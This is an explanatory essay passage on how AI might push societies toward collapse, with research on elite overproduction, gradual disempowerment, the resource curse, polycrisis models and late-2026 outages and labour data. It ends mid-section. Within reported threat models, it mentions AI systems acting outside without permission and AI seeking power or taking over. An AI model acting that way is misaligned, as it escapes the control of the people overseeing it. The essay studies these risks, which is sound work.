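Turchin forecast in 2010 that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe, even though violent unrest had been declining there for 25 to 40 years. Turchin and Korotayev later checked the forecast against counts of anti-government demonstrations and riots up to 2018. Demonstrations and riots had both increased about tenfold in the United States and followed the same pattern in Britain. Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain after 2010.

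The forecast was right about the direction, but this is weak evidence that the theory can predict a breakdown. In the United States, peaceful demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated the unrest of the late 1960s. Healthy democracies also allow peaceful demonstrations. The five countries' earlier peaks had come at different times, but the new rise came in all five at once. The 2008 financial crisis and the spread of social media could explain this timing just as well as pressures that built up separately in each country. A better test would include countries where the index was low, to see whether they stayed calm.

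Larger comparisons between countries give mixed results, partly because they count different kinds of unrest. In 1996 the economists Alberto Alesina and Roberto Perotti compared 71 countries over the years 1960 to 1985 and found more political instability where incomes were more unequal. In 2003 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin reported that income inequality did not help predict where civil wars had started since 1945, but poverty did. They took poverty mainly as a sign of a weak state. But in 2011 Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found that ethnic groups much richer or poorer than the rest of the country were more likely to fight.

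AI would probably widen the gap between owners and workers more than the gap between ethnic groups, and would do so first in rich countries, where civil wars have been rare. These studies therefore give little reason to expect inequality alone to cause civil war. The risk would be greater if the shock also left the state without the money to keep order or buy off its opponents.

Even if the theory is right, the instability it describes eventually ends. Turchin and Korotayev put the median length of such periods at 10 to 15 years and say that the pressures behind them have to reverse before they end. In past crises, the elite could shrink until there were enough posts for its members. If AI kept reducing the number of posts, the elite would have to keep shrinking too.

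### When the state no longer needs its people

Rebellion is only possible if people can still threaten those in power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI will take this ability away. Gradual disempowerment is their term for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the roles that gave people influence. This can happen without any AI seizing power, and every step may look sensible at the time.

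The argument starts with why governments look after their people. Elections are one reason, but governments have also needed workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out decisions. A state that wanted a productive workforce had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

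AI could remove these needs one at a time. As companies replace workers, the government gets more of its revenue from taxes on AI profits and less from taxes on wages. Automated surveillance and weapons reduce the number of people it needs to carry out its orders. Officials let AI systems draft and interpret the law, until it becomes too complicated for people to follow without them. Governments have strong reasons to accept these changes because the systems are cheaper and a country that refuses them may fall behind its rivals.

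People would lose control over the state even as it became more capable. This might look like good government at first, because crime could fall, services could improve, and people could still vote. But politicians would rely on AI to work out which laws to pass and what existing laws mean, and protests would lose their force once the state could predict them and no longer needed the protesters' work. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford researcher, describes a harsher version as a tail risk, in which AI concentrates the world economy, breaks democratic institutions and ruins human productivity. The closest precedent he gives is the cultural devastation of indigenous societies by colonialism.

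Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution doesn't fully solve the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. A strike would achieve nothing, and the government could threaten to stop the payments.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that governments listen to people mainly because they need their work. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because retirees vote in large numbers. One possible answer is that today's workers would defend the pension system because they expect to rely on it themselves. That protection would disappear if hardly anyone worked. No large country has ever had so few workers, so the best available evidence comes from governments that get most of their revenue from oil.

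### The comparison with oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil. Countries that live mainly on oil or minerals often treat their people badly, a pattern known as the resource curse. Their rulers can earn money without an educated population, so they have little financial reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger version of this effect on governments and companies, because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries.

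Oil does not always have this effect. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people stayed extremely poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, since rulers who feared an uprising built welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

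Democracies have done much better with oil income. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway, the best-known case, had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, and it put the income into a public fund that is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This evidence seriously weakens any claim that AI income must destroy democracy, since many of the countries that would receive it first are old democracies too.

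Norway is an imperfect test, though. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of its government's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The government still collects taxes from Norwegian workers, and it needs them to teach, nurse and drill. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive when its government gets a large income from something other than people's work, while most people still have jobs. It is unknown whether a democracy could survive after most people had stopped working.

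The comparison also depends on who earns the profits from AI. A country with an oil field can sell the oil for decades, but an AI company may lose its customers as soon as a rival offers a cheaper model. If competition pushed prices down to the cost of chips and electricity, most of the gain would go to the companies and people who use AI, and there might be no small group of owners as rich as an oil monarchy. Lower prices would help people who still had an income but would not replace lost wages.

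### A state too strong or too weak

Kulveit's group and Drago and Laine mostly fear a state that no longer has to listen to its citizens. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, think the state might also lose its ability to govern. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that a free society needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and a population strong enough to restrain the state. Borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, they call one that is too strong a "despotic Leviathan" and one that is too weak an "absent Leviathan". The corridor is narrow because each side keeps trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly strengthen one of them.

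Despotism could start with AI making it easier to monitor people. A police force can't watch every camera, but an AI system can, so the state could punish every small offence. Many laws are tolerable only because officials do not enforce them strictly. For example, human drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty crossing, and the police usually let it go. When Tesla's self-driving software did the same, American regulators made the company recall it in 2022. A government that applied the same standard to people would be oppressive even without passing a new law. As AI replaces officials who used their own judgement, the few people who control the system gain more power.

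Private individuals and companies may adopt AI faster than the government does. They could use it to hide money in complicated financial structures or create false identities, while billions of AI agents could produce more transactions than officials could follow. Lost wages would make it even harder to collect taxes. Wages are easy to tax because employers report them and usually deduct the tax before paying workers. Profits are easier to move abroad or disguise, so a shift from wages to profits could reduce tax revenue even if the economy grew.

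Better technology does not automatically help a slow government. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study of a fraud detection system that correctly identified fake companies, but the tax department often acted late or inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up on the warnings. *AI and Leviathan Part III*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Hammond works, describes a weak state as the default outcome, with slow governments either breaking apart or retreating to a few core tasks.

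Job losses could also push a country towards despotism. Bullock and colleagues cite an argument that factory employment helped democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Factory workers could organise in one place and stop production. People who have lost their jobs to AI can't do this, so an AI shock could reduce the state's revenue and the population's bargaining power at the same time.

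This account is hard to test because nobody has measured where the corridor's walls are. Almost any bad outcome would fit it, and it does not predict which side a given country will hit. A state can also fail on both sides at once. In Equatorial Guinea, the security services are strong, but the rest of the state barely exists. A government equipped with AI might likewise be able to find every critic but not run a hospital. That combination is especially dangerous because people would lose both the services they need and any peaceful way to demand them.

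### HANDY: collapse through inequality alone

In none of these accounts does inequality starve a society directly. It does in HANDY, a simple mathematical model that Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, adapted from equations for wolves and rabbits. People take the place of the wolves and natural resources take the place of the rabbits. The model has four variables:

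| Variable | What increases it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Commoners | Births | Deaths, which rise when stored wealth runs short |
| Elites | Births | Deaths, which rise only when wealth is almost gone |
| Nature | Regrowth, which is fastest at half of nature's maximum | Extraction by Commoners |
| Wealth | Production by Commoners | Consumption by both classes |

Yearly production is

*δ* × Commoners × Nature,

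where *δ* is how much each worker extracts. Elites produce nothing, but each one consumes *κ* times as much as a Commoner.

In the run that isolates inequality, both classes have a birth rate of 3 per cent a year and a normal death rate of 1 per cent, which can rise to 7 per cent in a famine. Workers extract at the best sustainable rate. Without Elites, the population would settle at 75,000. The run adds an Elite population of a thousandth of one person and sets *κ* at 100.

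For about 500 years almost nothing seems to change. The number of Elites grows by 2 per cent a year and reaches about 20 in that time. After another 200 years there are about 1,000, and they want as much as 100,000 Commoners would. The Commoners begin to starve. The Elites keep growing at their full rate much longer, because their famine starts only when wealth falls to 1 per cent of the level at which the Commoners' famine starts. Eventually the Commoners die out, leaving nobody to produce anything, so the Elites die too and nature recovers completely.

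Motesharrei and colleagues call this a Type-L collapse, because labour disappears, and suggest the Maya as a historical example. In a Type-N collapse, people exhaust nature first. Some of these collapses are reversible. In a society without Elites, extracting at four times the best rate leads to repeated collapses, but the society recovers each time nature grows back. At 5.5 times the best rate, people use up nature entirely, so it cannot regrow and the collapse is permanent.

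The inequality run depends heavily on the Elites' birth rate. In another run, each Elite consumes ten times as much as a Commoner, but Elites have 2 births per 100 people a year and Commoners have 6.5. That society is stable, even with about 65 Elites for every 100 Commoners. In a modern economy, a few thousand billionaires could not eat a whole country's food. Their machines might be a bigger problem. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy.

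AI also undermines the model's assumption that only Commoners produce wealth. If machines did the same work, production would become

*δ* × (Commoners + Machines) × Nature,

and it would continue even if every Commoner lost their income. The Elites would no longer destroy themselves by starving their workers. A Type-L collapse would turn into something closer to lock-in, with a rich minority that lived on without the rest. Meanwhile, the machines could extract resources faster than people ever did, so a Type-N collapse would become more likely unless somebody limited them.

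Motesharrei and colleagues present HANDY as a tool for thought experiments, not a description of any particular society. They keep inequality fixed within each run, so the Commoners can never win higher pay or overthrow the Elites. They also assume that people consume more as technology improves, which cancels out the gains in efficiency. We therefore can't use HANDY to estimate how likely AI is to cause a collapse.

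### Would voters allow it?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks democracy would prevent the worst outcomes. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), he writes that the feared "permanent underclass", left by AI without valuable work or any chance to rise, is "not tenable" as long as the United States stays a democracy. He argues that few politicians in either main party strictly believe in free markets, and that dislike of AI unites voters who agree on little else. If most voters suffered, he thinks the government would have to respond, though he expects better policies if people prepare them in advance.

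Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend a broader version of this view in *Liberalism Forever*, arguing that writers on gradual disempowerment underestimate how democracies with market economies have corrected course after earlier predictions of crisis. The welfare states of the early twentieth century support their argument, since governments responded to the severe hardship and unrest caused by industrialisation with social insurance and labour laws. But the workers who won those reforms could strike, and armies then needed them as soldiers. The precedent is less reassuring if governments gave way for those reasons.

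Barak accepts that his argument assumes democracy will survive, and he gives several reasons it might not. Legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive branch, so they may be unable to keep the executive in check. Existing laws were not written for mass surveillance or automated decisions on today's scale. A government that wanted to harass its opponents through the tax office would once have needed many officials, some of whom might have resigned or told a journalist, but AI systems might do the same work without refusing or exposing it.

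Voters are therefore in the strongest position early on, while most of them still have jobs and the government still needs their taxes. But the damage is also hardest to see then, because laid-off professionals can live on their savings for a while, as in the Citrini scenario. If voters wait until most people have lost their jobs, they may still have a majority, but they will have to rely on officials and courts to carry out their decisions.

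## How would separate failures combine into a total collapse?

A country can usually repair one failed system because the others still work. If a storm brings down power lines, the electricity company can phone its engineers, pay them and send them out in trucks with full tanks. If phones, payments and fuel deliveries have failed too, the same repair could take weeks instead of days. Total collapse would therefore probably involve several failures that prolong one another. This is a polycrisis, a set of interacting crises that do more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone.

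### Bales's polycrisis model

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) claims that AI will cause several different harms, that these harms will make each other much worse, and that together they will cause an existential catastrophe. He argues only that this is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely. He compares his approach to NASA studying how a space mission could fail without assuming that it will.

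Bales assumes that the world changes quickly but stays recognisable. In that world, many governments and companies share power, people can keep up with events if they use AI tools, and no AI pursues a single goal without limit. The harms he lists are mostly familiar. People may misuse AI for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons. AI systems that run hospitals or power grids may fail by accident. Even if everyone uses AI as intended, it may lower wages, put people out of work and concentrate wealth. He leaves out environmental damage. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) expect this damage to spread through feedbacks too. For example, more efficient technology can lead people to use it so much more that total consumption rises. They say the size of such effects is uncertain.

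The claim that AI's harms will make each other much worse needs more argument than the claim that AI will cause several harms. An invented example shows how it could be true. Suppose a country's emergency services can handle ten serious incidents a month. Cyberattacks cause six, and unrest over lost jobs causes another six. The services could cope with either problem alone, but together they leave two incidents a month unresolved, which creates a backlog of 24 after a year. If the unrest also reduces the services' capacity from ten to eight, the backlog after a year is 48, even though no single incident has become more serious.

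Bales relies on the same kind of mechanism. He argues that some harms weaken a society's general ability to respond to problems, which makes all the other harms worse. He describes four ways this could happen.

Bales argues that unemployment and inequality could break the social contract, relying partly on Turchin's theory of competition within the elite. Years of instability or attempted coups would leave the government less able to do anything else.

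Dealing with AI's harms could also exhaust a society's capacity. At the worst points of the Covid pandemic, British hospitals had little room for other patients. A long series of disasters can cause "disaster fatigue", in which people become defeatist and institutions work badly. The society may then fail to make good use of its remaining money and equipment.

Wealth could protect elites from the damage. When an accident closes a public hospital, rich people can go to a private one, so they may not notice the problem or may have little reason to fix it. The Elites in HANDY are an extreme case, since they keep eating long after the Commoners have begun to starve. But money offers less protection against some failures than others. A private hospital also needs electricity and water, so rich people would notice a long blackout much sooner than a slow decline in public services.

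Finally, disinformation could make it hard for people to agree on what is wrong. The problem is worse when the world is changing fast, because even careful people struggle to stay informed. Bales describes a possible loop in which disinformation makes society work less well, more people lose their jobs and feel alienated, and alienated people are easier to deceive. As with the layoffs in the Citrini scenario, such a loop is most dangerous if each round is nearly as large as the last.

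### Where a polycrisis could end

Bales gives three possible end points. One is extreme concentration of power, in which the people with the best AI gain so much wealth and military strength that weakened institutions can't restrain them. Another is systemic loss of control, which closely resembles gradual disempowerment. Many of the AI systems in charge would serve the interests of one group, or pursue easily measured targets, such as GDP, at the expense of people's wellbeing. The third is a takeover by AI systems that seek power for themselves. Bales thinks a polycrisis would make a takeover easier because AI systems would already hold more power and a divided society would be slower to notice and resist.

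All three outcomes on this list leave power with a few people or with AI systems, so they are closer to lock-in than to total collapse. Bales comes nearest to collapse in a footnote, where he says that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to other disasters, such as a pandemic or nuclear war. In another footnote, he suggests that governments might first become weak and then fall to coups whose leaders build strong authoritarian states. In that case, a temporary breakdown could lead to a lasting dictatorship.

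### Gradual damage or a single blow

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and keep or regain its functions. Eventually a trigger causes a collapse from which the society can't recover. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which one abrupt event ruins humanity's future. The best-known example is a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do so.

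| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent AI | Many AI systems, none of them an existential threat alone |
| Spread | The AI reaches almost every important system | Disruptions pass along particular connections, such as from power to banking |
| Course | Rapid, with nothing to slow it down | Slow damage with partial recoveries, then sudden failure |

Precautions against one route may do nothing about the other. A government could prevent anyone from building a superintelligent AI and still let ordinary AI systems undermine its banks, courts and power grid. After an accumulative collapse, people might blame the final event, although a healthier society would have survived it.

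Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and criminals can take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets, people riot, and disinformation hinders efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

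This scenario is a poor test of the hypothesis because its trigger is so large. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a society that is fragile enough, but a successful attack on the power grids of three continents might devastate a healthy society too. To support the hypothesis, a scenario would need a trigger that the same society could have survived ten years earlier.

### Stages of the passage

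Kasirzadeh borrows four phases from systems analysis: a disturbance occurs, it spreads, its effects grow, and the whole system changes to a different state. For an AI shock, it is useful to add the period of strain beforehand and to distinguish five stages:

| Stage | What happens | What could stop it getting worse |
|---|---|---|
| Strain | People lose jobs, tax revenue falls and disruptions become more common, but essential services still work | Spare money and staff, public trust |
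| Overload | Problems arrive faster than institutions can solve them | Postponing less urgent work, outside help |
| Trigger | A bank failure, attack or blackout hits the weakened society | Working backups, a quick response |
| Spread | Each failure causes others and delays their repair | Disconnecting damaged systems, running services by hand |
| Settling | The society recovers, stays in ruins or comes under a new kind of order | Surviving skills, equipment and institutions |

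These stages are only a way to put events in order. Nobody has observed a collapse caused by AI, and a real one might skip stages or repeat them. For example, a country could go from overload back to strain many times. The stages could also differ in length, since strain might last for decades while a failure can spread through a power grid in minutes.

Overload may be the hardest stage to recognise. Suppose a tax office takes three months instead of one to answer letters. It still answers them, so it seems to be working, but a cyberattack that closes it for a month would now cause much more trouble. After the later stages, the society can still go back unless it has passed a threshold beyond which the damage sustains itself.

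### Barak's "hot mess"

Boaz Barak offers a scenario with a smaller trigger in his essay on Windows on Theory. He uses the term "hot mess" for a bad outcome with no single cause, and compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved had intended to become a four-year global conflict. His example has about eight steps:

1. Many people lose their jobs, blame AI and turn against it.
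2. Public opposition slows the construction of data centres, so computing power becomes scarce.
3. AI companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, which increases inequality.
4. Terrorists use AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage.
5. The American government panics and restricts new models to AI companies' own research and to national security.
6. Rumours spread about the secret models, partly because one or two of them have acted in the outside world without permission.
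7. China stops releasing its models openly and starts a secret programme of its own.
8. One side comes to believe that it has a large but temporary lead, and is tempted to strike first.

This example fits the accumulative hypothesis better than Kasirzadeh's own scenario does, because the attack would be survivable if governments reacted calmly. Much of the damage comes from people's reactions. Voters oppose data centres because they fear for their jobs, and the government restricts models because it fears another attack. Each decision is understandable, but together they produce an arms race in which neither side knows what the other has built.

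The same feature gives governments many chances to stop. Congress could support people who lose their jobs, or the two countries could agree to inspections. Barak's story also ends before the strike, so it doesn't show that a collapse would follow. A nuclear war could cause one, but a limited attack on data centres might leave both countries' food and water supplies working.

Barak thinks the transition to advanced AI will more likely than not go well, but he guesses that if it ends badly, it will be through some kind of "hot mess". He defines this category broadly enough to include almost any combination of problems, so the guess is safer than it sounds.

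### How technical failures spread

Bales and Kasirzadeh both expect damage to spread from one essential service to another. Shared software can spread it very quickly, because one fault reaches every organisation that uses the software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries on the same day. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that shared AI models carry the same risk.

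Power failures spread because electricity from a transmission line that shuts down flows through neighbouring lines instead. If those lines are already close to their limits, they overload and shut down too. In August 2003 this process left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, after several lines in Ohio sagged into trees. Payments can fail if the bank at either end stops working. Flight delays continue after the original fault is gone because planes and crews are in the wrong cities.

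Systems that depend on each other are more fragile than they look separately. Kasirzadeh cites a 2010 paper by the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, who studied pairs of networks in which each point in one needs a partner in the other, much as a power station needs communications to control it and a communications centre needs electricity. If each point has four random connections on average and points fail at random, a single network keeps a connected core until about 75 per cent of its points have failed. A pair of dependent networks collapses when only about 39 per cent of the points in one have failed. The collapse is also sudden, with almost a third of the points still working just before that level and practically none just after it.

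Real systems are less fragile than this model. Hospitals have generators, telephone masts have batteries, and engineers can disconnect a damaged part of the grid before it affects the rest. But most of these protections last only hours or days. A generator keeps a hospital running during a long blackout only if someone can pay for fuel and deliver it.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 several large organisations had serious technical failures within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, described them for the Associated Press:

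| Date | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 November | Microsoft's email and other office services | A hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | American air traffic control | The faulty installation of a router |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | A computer system at United Airlines | No detailed explanation |
| 17 November | Some Apple services, including the App Store | An internal update |
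| 17 November | Sign-ins at the hotel company Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, probably including security patches |

The most serious failure was at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), an Associated Press account carried by MPR News, describes how technicians in El Dorado, Arkansas, tried and failed to install a new router on 21 October. On 13 November they tried again and went ahead even though a flaw in the fibre optic line was preventing the router from configuring itself. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, which overwhelmed the FAA's network. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights,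 and at times the trouble affected both main and backup lines.

According to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the problem began at about 3.30 p.m. and the agency halted flights as a precaution. The stop lasted more than four hours, making it the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes the router installation as the "preliminary root cause", so the explanation may still change. L3Harris, the contractor, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic.

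The incident shows that a small fault can spread far, and that a backup can pass on a failure instead of containing it. Halting flights made passengers miss their connections, but it limited the harm because the FAA did not have to guide thousands more planes with unreliable radar.

The payment failure spread much less. Customers of other banks had delays only when they sent money to or received money from a Chase customer (Veiga, 2026, *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*). The payment service Zelle kept working, and Chase customers could still access their accounts and money. Chase expected to fix the problem the same day.

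Investigators have found no common cause. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage. It had recently helped people find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart after this patching. Senator Mark Warner, whom Grantham-Philips and colleagues quote, thought the disruptions were probably an unintended result of efforts to make systems safer.

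The week's outages therefore caused strain but not collapse. They would have become a polycrisis only if they had prolonged each other, for instance if the failure of Microsoft's email had kept the FAA's engineers from finding the router. There is no sign that this happened. Each organisation could repair its own system because it still had electricity, staff and working suppliers. That is reassuring about brief failures with separate causes, but it is little evidence of how the same organisations would manage during a month-long blackout.

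### Would the harms really add up?

Bales accepts that harms can also offset each other. Governments might regulate AI more carefully after a dramatic AI accident, which would reduce other dangers. AI could also make governments more capable, and people who had lived through a polycrisis might be more wary of giving AI power. He sets most such benefits aside because he wants to understand the worst cases, where he expects the harms to dominate. This is reasonable for showing how a catastrophe might happen, but we can't use his argument to estimate how likely one is, because an estimate would have to include the benefits.

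In cybersecurity, for example, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end. If writing code costs almost nothing, companies no longer have to choose between fixing bugs and adding features, and even a small hospital could have AI agents watching its network all night. But he accepts that attackers may adopt the technology sooner. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is currently better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. If both are right, the danger is greatest in the next few years, and a society that gets through them could become safer than before.

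Long chains of events are also unlikely. If each of the eight steps in Barak's scenario had a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all eight happening would be less than 6 per cent. The best reply is that each step may make the next more likely. If the first step had a 70 per cent chance and each of the others had 90 per cent, the chance of all eight would be about 33 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but these examples show that the result depends heavily on how strongly the steps are connected.

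Collapse could also happen in many other ways. If there were ten unrelated routes to it, each with a 2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18 per cent. But the routes writers describe are closely related. Most of them require both severe unemployment and a government that responds badly, so good economic policy could close many of them at once.

Perhaps the strongest reason to doubt that separate failures would combine into a total collapse is that most failures stay local. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more closely connected, and gives Covid as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since governments kept working and most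 economies regained their earlier output within a few years.

Kasirzadeh also answers the criticism that her model is too complicated to use. She proposes that regulators in different sectors track disruptions and share their data, so they can see when damage is building up. This would help, but she doesn't say how much damage would be critical. Until that is known, regulators can't tell whether a week like the one in November 2026 is a warning or bad luck.

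Close connections also help with recovery. Electricity companies often send repair crews to neighbouring regions after a big storm, and countries send food and medicine after earthquakes. Regions can provide this help only if they are still working themselves, so failures in many regions at once would be much harder to repair than the same number of failures spread over several years.

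## What do the signs show so far, and how likely is collapse?

If AI were already pushing the United States towards total collapse, the first signs would probably appear in jobs and pay, because most of the routes described so far begin there. At the end of 2026 the signs are mixed. Few people are unemployed, but employers are hiring slowly and prices are rising faster than wages.

### The labour market at the end of 2026

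The unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. The number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million over the same period (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. It was the third monthly loss of the year, after February and July (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). One such month is weak evidence, because *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it reaches about 122,000 jobs. Even the gap between the forecast and the result could be noise.

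The labour force shrank too, by 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). This can lower the unemployment rate because the government generally counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks. Suppose 5 people in a labour force of 100 have no job. If one of them gives up looking, the official rate falls from 5 per cent to about 4 per cent (4 out of 99), although nobody has found work.

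Something similar could explain the past year. The number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million and the labour force by about 1 million, so the number of people with jobs hardly changed. In October, 448,000 people had stopped looking for work because they believed there were no jobs for them. Counting them as unemployed would raise that month's unemployment rate from 4.1 to 4.4 per cent. About 5.5 million more wanted a job but either were not looking for other reasons or could not have started one. Counting both groups would raise the rate to 7.4 per cent.

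The economist Justin Wolfers thinks most of the shrinkage has other causes. In *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?* (Wolfers, 2026), he points out that the baby boomers are retiring and that more people probably left the United States than moved there in 2025. A country with fewer workers needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The old rule of thumb was about 100,000 new jobs a month, but recent estimates range from 77,000 (the Kansas City Fed) to slightly below zero (the Dallas Fed). Employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month from September to November, which is enough by most of these estimates.

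*No, Unemployment Isn't Falling Because Workers Are Giving Up* (Wolfers, 2026) also tests whether people have stopped looking for work, using data on those aged 25 to 54, most of whom are too old to be students and too young to have retired. The share of them with a job has been roughly flat for three or four years, which is strong evidence against a hidden wave of job losses among experienced workers. It is much weaker evidence about people in their early twenties, whom AI seems to be affecting first.

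Pay is more worrying. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0 per cent over the year, the slowest pace since May 2021, while prices rose by 3.7 per cent. An hour's work therefore bought about 0.7 per cent less than a year earlier. An AI shock could look like this, with companies producing more per worker and passing little of the gain on to staff. But a rise in inflation would have the same effect, because employers usually raise pay later than shops raise prices.

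### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on AI's role. The Stanford economists used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. They followed one set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using ratings of how much a language model could speed up or take over each task. They also used data on people's requests to Anthropic's model Claude, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. They then compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

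They found no economy-wide job losses from AI. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If both sets of jobs had started with 100 young workers, the exposed jobs would have ended with 89 and the others with 110. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 per cent below where it would be had it kept pace with the others. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

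Employment of young people in these jobs fell mostly because companies hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. Young workers left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do their work for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it as an aid. Basic salaries changed little, though the records omit bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay in exposed professions.

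The study doesn't prove that AI caused the gap, as its authors stress. Exposed jobs differ from the rest in many ways, so they checked several other explanations. The table compares young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
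| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Allowing for education makes the biggest difference, but that difference is hard to interpret. If the pandemic damaged young people's education, employers might be avoiding recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is particularly good at what people learn from textbooks, so allowing for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

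The pandemic also makes the timing harder to interpret. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI rose by 13 points relative to other jobs up to the middle of 2020, and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but the other 17 came after November 2022 and need a different explanation.

The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. A large government survey shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which could be due to chance, while the payroll data show 13 points for the same period. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration.

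Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be far too small to bring down an economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed jobs in 2022. The missing jobs therefore come to at most about 1 per cent of employment at these firms, and most of them would have paid junior salaries. The longer-term danger is that a profession which stops training beginners will run short of experts.

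### Studies that find no effect, or another cause

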